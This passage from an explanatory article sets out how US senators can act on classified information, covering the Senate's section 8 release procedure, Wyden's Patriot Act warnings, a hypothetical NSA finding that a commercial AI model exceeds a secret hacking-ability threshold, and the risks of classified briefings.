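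Aides who break the rules can lose their clearances and jobs. If the Senate's security office concludes that an aide broke them on purpose, it can refer the case to the Justice Department.

### Releasing a secret over the president's objection

A legislator who wants to make a secret public usually asks the executive branch to declassify it, but this can fail even when the law sets a deadline. In March 2026 the court that supervises Section 702 issued a secret ruling. Wyden told colleagues in April that it had found "major compliance problems". He offered to accept a short extension of the law if the ruling was declassified, but Cotton objected, according to the advocacy group Demand Progress's statement *Wyden to Force Declassification of Secret Court Opinion on FISA “Serious Abuses”* (2026).

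Cotton and Warner had asked for the ruling's publication by 15 May. The law required the government to declassify it or publish a summary by 13 September. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reported that the government had done neither by 27 October.

The Senate can release such material without the president's agreement. Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, which created the intelligence committee in 1976, lets the committee publish information it holds if a majority decides this would serve the public interest. If the information is classified, it came from the executive branch, and the executive wants it kept secret, the committee must follow the steps below, as described in Point of Order's *A Closer Look at the Senate’s Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014).

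| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for release | Intelligence committee | None |
| Consultation before formal notice to the president | Committee and the Senate's two party leaders | None |
| Chance to object | President | Five days from notice |
| Referral to the full Senate | Committee majority, or the two leaders jointly | None |
| Debate in closed session | Full Senate | Starts on the fourth day after referral and ends by the ninth |
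| Vote in open session, without further debate | Full Senate | Immediately after the closed debate |

If the president does not object within five days, the committee can publish. To object, he must personally certify in writing that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure. The Senate can then approve the release, reject it or let the committee decide. If the committee referred the dispute on the day the president objected, the Senate would vote within about two weeks of his receiving notice, which is less than half of the 30-day review window for a new AI model.

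But the procedure has rarely got past the first step, if it got that far. As of 2014 the full Senate had apparently never voted under section 8. In July 2003 Bob Graham, a Florida Democrat who had chaired the committee until that January, asked it to release parts of a congressional inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to the Anchorage Daily News (2013), his successor, Pat Roberts, and Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat, refused without a vote. Rockefeller had complained to Cheney that July about the secrecy surrounding the NSA's wiretaps.

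Kate Martin, who directed a civil liberties group, told the newspaper that section 8 could still help the committee in negotiations, because officials might agree to release something if they thought the Senate would otherwise publish more. But senators can only use section 8 this way if they know about it, and when the newspaper asked Wyden and a Republican colleague about the provision in 2013, neither knew it existed.

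The committee published a redacted summary of its study of CIA detention in December 2014, after long negotiations with the executive branch. It did not publish the full study. A journalist sued to obtain it, and in 2021 the Senate authorised its lawyers to defend the committee, according to the Congressional Record (2021).

A senator who reads an NSA report as a member of the Armed Services Committee cannot start the Section 8 procedure there, because it covers only information in the intelligence committee's possession. The intelligence committee would need to have a copy, and a majority of its members would need to agree with her. The House intelligence committee has a similar procedure for taking a dispute with the president to a secret session of the House.

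### Wyden's warnings about the Patriot Act

Wyden's experience shows how little a well-informed senator may be able to say. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 2001, gave the government wider powers to collect records. On 2 February 2011 the intelligence committees received a secret report on how the government was using the Act. Wyden learned that officials were interpreting it far more broadly than its text suggested and using it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans.

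In May, as the Senate was about to extend the Act for four years, Wyden and three colleagues proposed an amendment to make the attorney general publish the official interpretation. In a speech on 26 May (Senator Wyden's office, 2011), Wyden warned that when Americans learned how their government had secretly interpreted the Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". He predicted that they would ask why their senators had not known about the interpretation before voting.

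He could reveal that a secret interpretation existed and that it troubled him. He could not describe it or mention phone records, so most listeners could not judge whether he was exaggerating. His amendment gave outsiders slightly more information. Its text mentioned the February report, and emptywheel's blog post *Wyden and Udall Want Obama to Admit to Secret Collection Program* (2011) concluded that the administration had briefed the committees on a collection programme that stretched the law.

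Wyden withdrew the amendment the same day in exchange for a promise of closed hearings from Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee. The majority leader would also try to arrange a vote on another bill by 30 September if Wyden was still dissatisfied, according to the Congressional Record's *Senate Colloquy on Secret Law* (2011). But the interpretation stayed secret. Common Dreams (2012) reported that in March 2012 Wyden and Mark Udall, a Colorado Democrat on the committee, wrote to the attorney general that most Americans would be stunned by how secret court opinions had interpreted section 215 of the Act. That section dealt with orders for business records, so naming it gave the public a narrower idea of what the secret interpretation covered.

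The public debate began in June 2013, after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked a secret court order for the phone records. That July, Wyden said the leak had started the conversation that he had spent two years failing to start. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records under the Act in 2015.

Wyden's lawful warnings evidently did not change the policy on their own. He could have read the details on the Senate floor without risking prosecution, but the Senate might have punished him, and the agencies might have told the committee less in future. He might also have asked for a vote under section 8, if he had known about it. He would probably have lost, since even the committee's chairwoman, a Democrat, defended the programme. But the vote would have forced his colleagues to decide whether the secrecy served the public.

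### A model on sale that fails a secret test

Suppose a senator on the intelligence committee reads an NSA report on an AI model that anyone can buy. The agency tested the model as an ordinary customer, and it scored above the government's secret threshold for hacking ability. The developer never joined the voluntary review, so it may not know that its model crossed the threshold.

| Lawful step | Whom it reaches | Main limit |
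|---|---|---|
| Question the NSA's director in a closed hearing | The committee and the officials present | Officials can refuse to answer or to act |
| Ask the NSA to warn the developer | The company | The NSA decides how much to share |
| Ask the committee to share the report | Selected senators or committees | They must keep the secret too |
| Seek a secret session | All senators | They must keep the secret too |
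| Write a term into the authorisation bill or its annex | The intelligence agencies | It takes months and would not stop private sales |
| Hold up money or a nominee | The White House and the agency | She cannot explain why in public |
| Ask the executive branch to declassify the finding | Everyone, if officials agree | Officials can refuse |
| Use section 8 | Everyone, even if the president objects | She needs a committee majority and perhaps the Senate's |
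| Ask Congress's auditor, GAO, to test products on sale | Everyone | It may take months and miss the problem |

The legislator should start by asking the NSA to warn the developer, because the company can improve the model's safeguards within days and no other step protects customers as quickly. Trump's June order lets the agencies share assessments with developers, so the NSA cannot object that it lacks permission. In the closed hearing, she could set a deadline for the director to report what the company did.

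She could also ask officials to declassify a single sentence, such as "this model exceeded the government's threshold for hacking ability". Obama's classification order allows them to declassify information when the public interest in disclosure outweighs the need to protect it. Criminals would learn from even one sentence which product to try, so the developer should have a short time to respond before it is published. Once it is public, hospitals and banks would benefit from knowing they might face better-equipped attackers.

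If the senator asked GAO, its auditors could repeat their covert test on several popular models and publish the results without relying on the NSA's report. She would have to word her request so that it did not reveal which model worried her.

If all this failed, she could still read the report aloud in the Senate. The Speech or Debate Clause would protect her from prosecution, but the Senate could still expel her. She should first be very sure she understands the test, perhaps by going through it with a cleared aide. She should then read the conclusion and omit the method of attack.

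### Can a briefing silence a critic?

Some legislators might be better off without a classified briefing. A senator who has read only newspapers can repeat anything in them. Once she has read the classified report, she has to remember where she learned each fact, and officials can accuse her of leaking when she repeats one that was already public. An administration could brief its critics to keep them quiet.

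In May 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, of "blabbing" about a classified briefing after Kelly said on television that the war with Iran had badly depleted American stocks of certain missiles. Hegseth said the Pentagon's lawyers would review the remarks. Kelly replied with a video from a public hearing the week before, in which Hegseth had said that replacing some of the stocks would take years, according to KJLH's *Hegseth again looks to punish Democratic Sen. Mark Kelly over military comments*.

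Kelly had an unusually good answer because the evidence was on video. He was also more exposed than most members, since he is a retired naval officer and Hegseth had already tried to reduce his rank and pension over an earlier video. Other members who see such a case may decide to say nothing about a subject they have been briefed on, even when the facts are in the newspapers.

A senator who refuses briefings may criticise the wrong thing. Wyden would have had no reason to warn anyone about the Patriot Act in 2011 without access to the secret report. A senator who knows the results of an AI test can ask better questions in public, press officials in private and avoid repeating a false rumour. For most members, these benefits outweigh the risk of a false accusation, especially if they take precautions.

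A senator can save dated copies of the public sources before she enters the secure room, and ask the briefers which points are already public. If she wants to repeat a contested fact, she can do so in a Senate speech, where the Speech or Debate Clause protects her, before repeating it on television. An aide who has not attended the briefing can draft the senator's public statements from the saved sources, which makes her much less likely to reveal a secret by accident.
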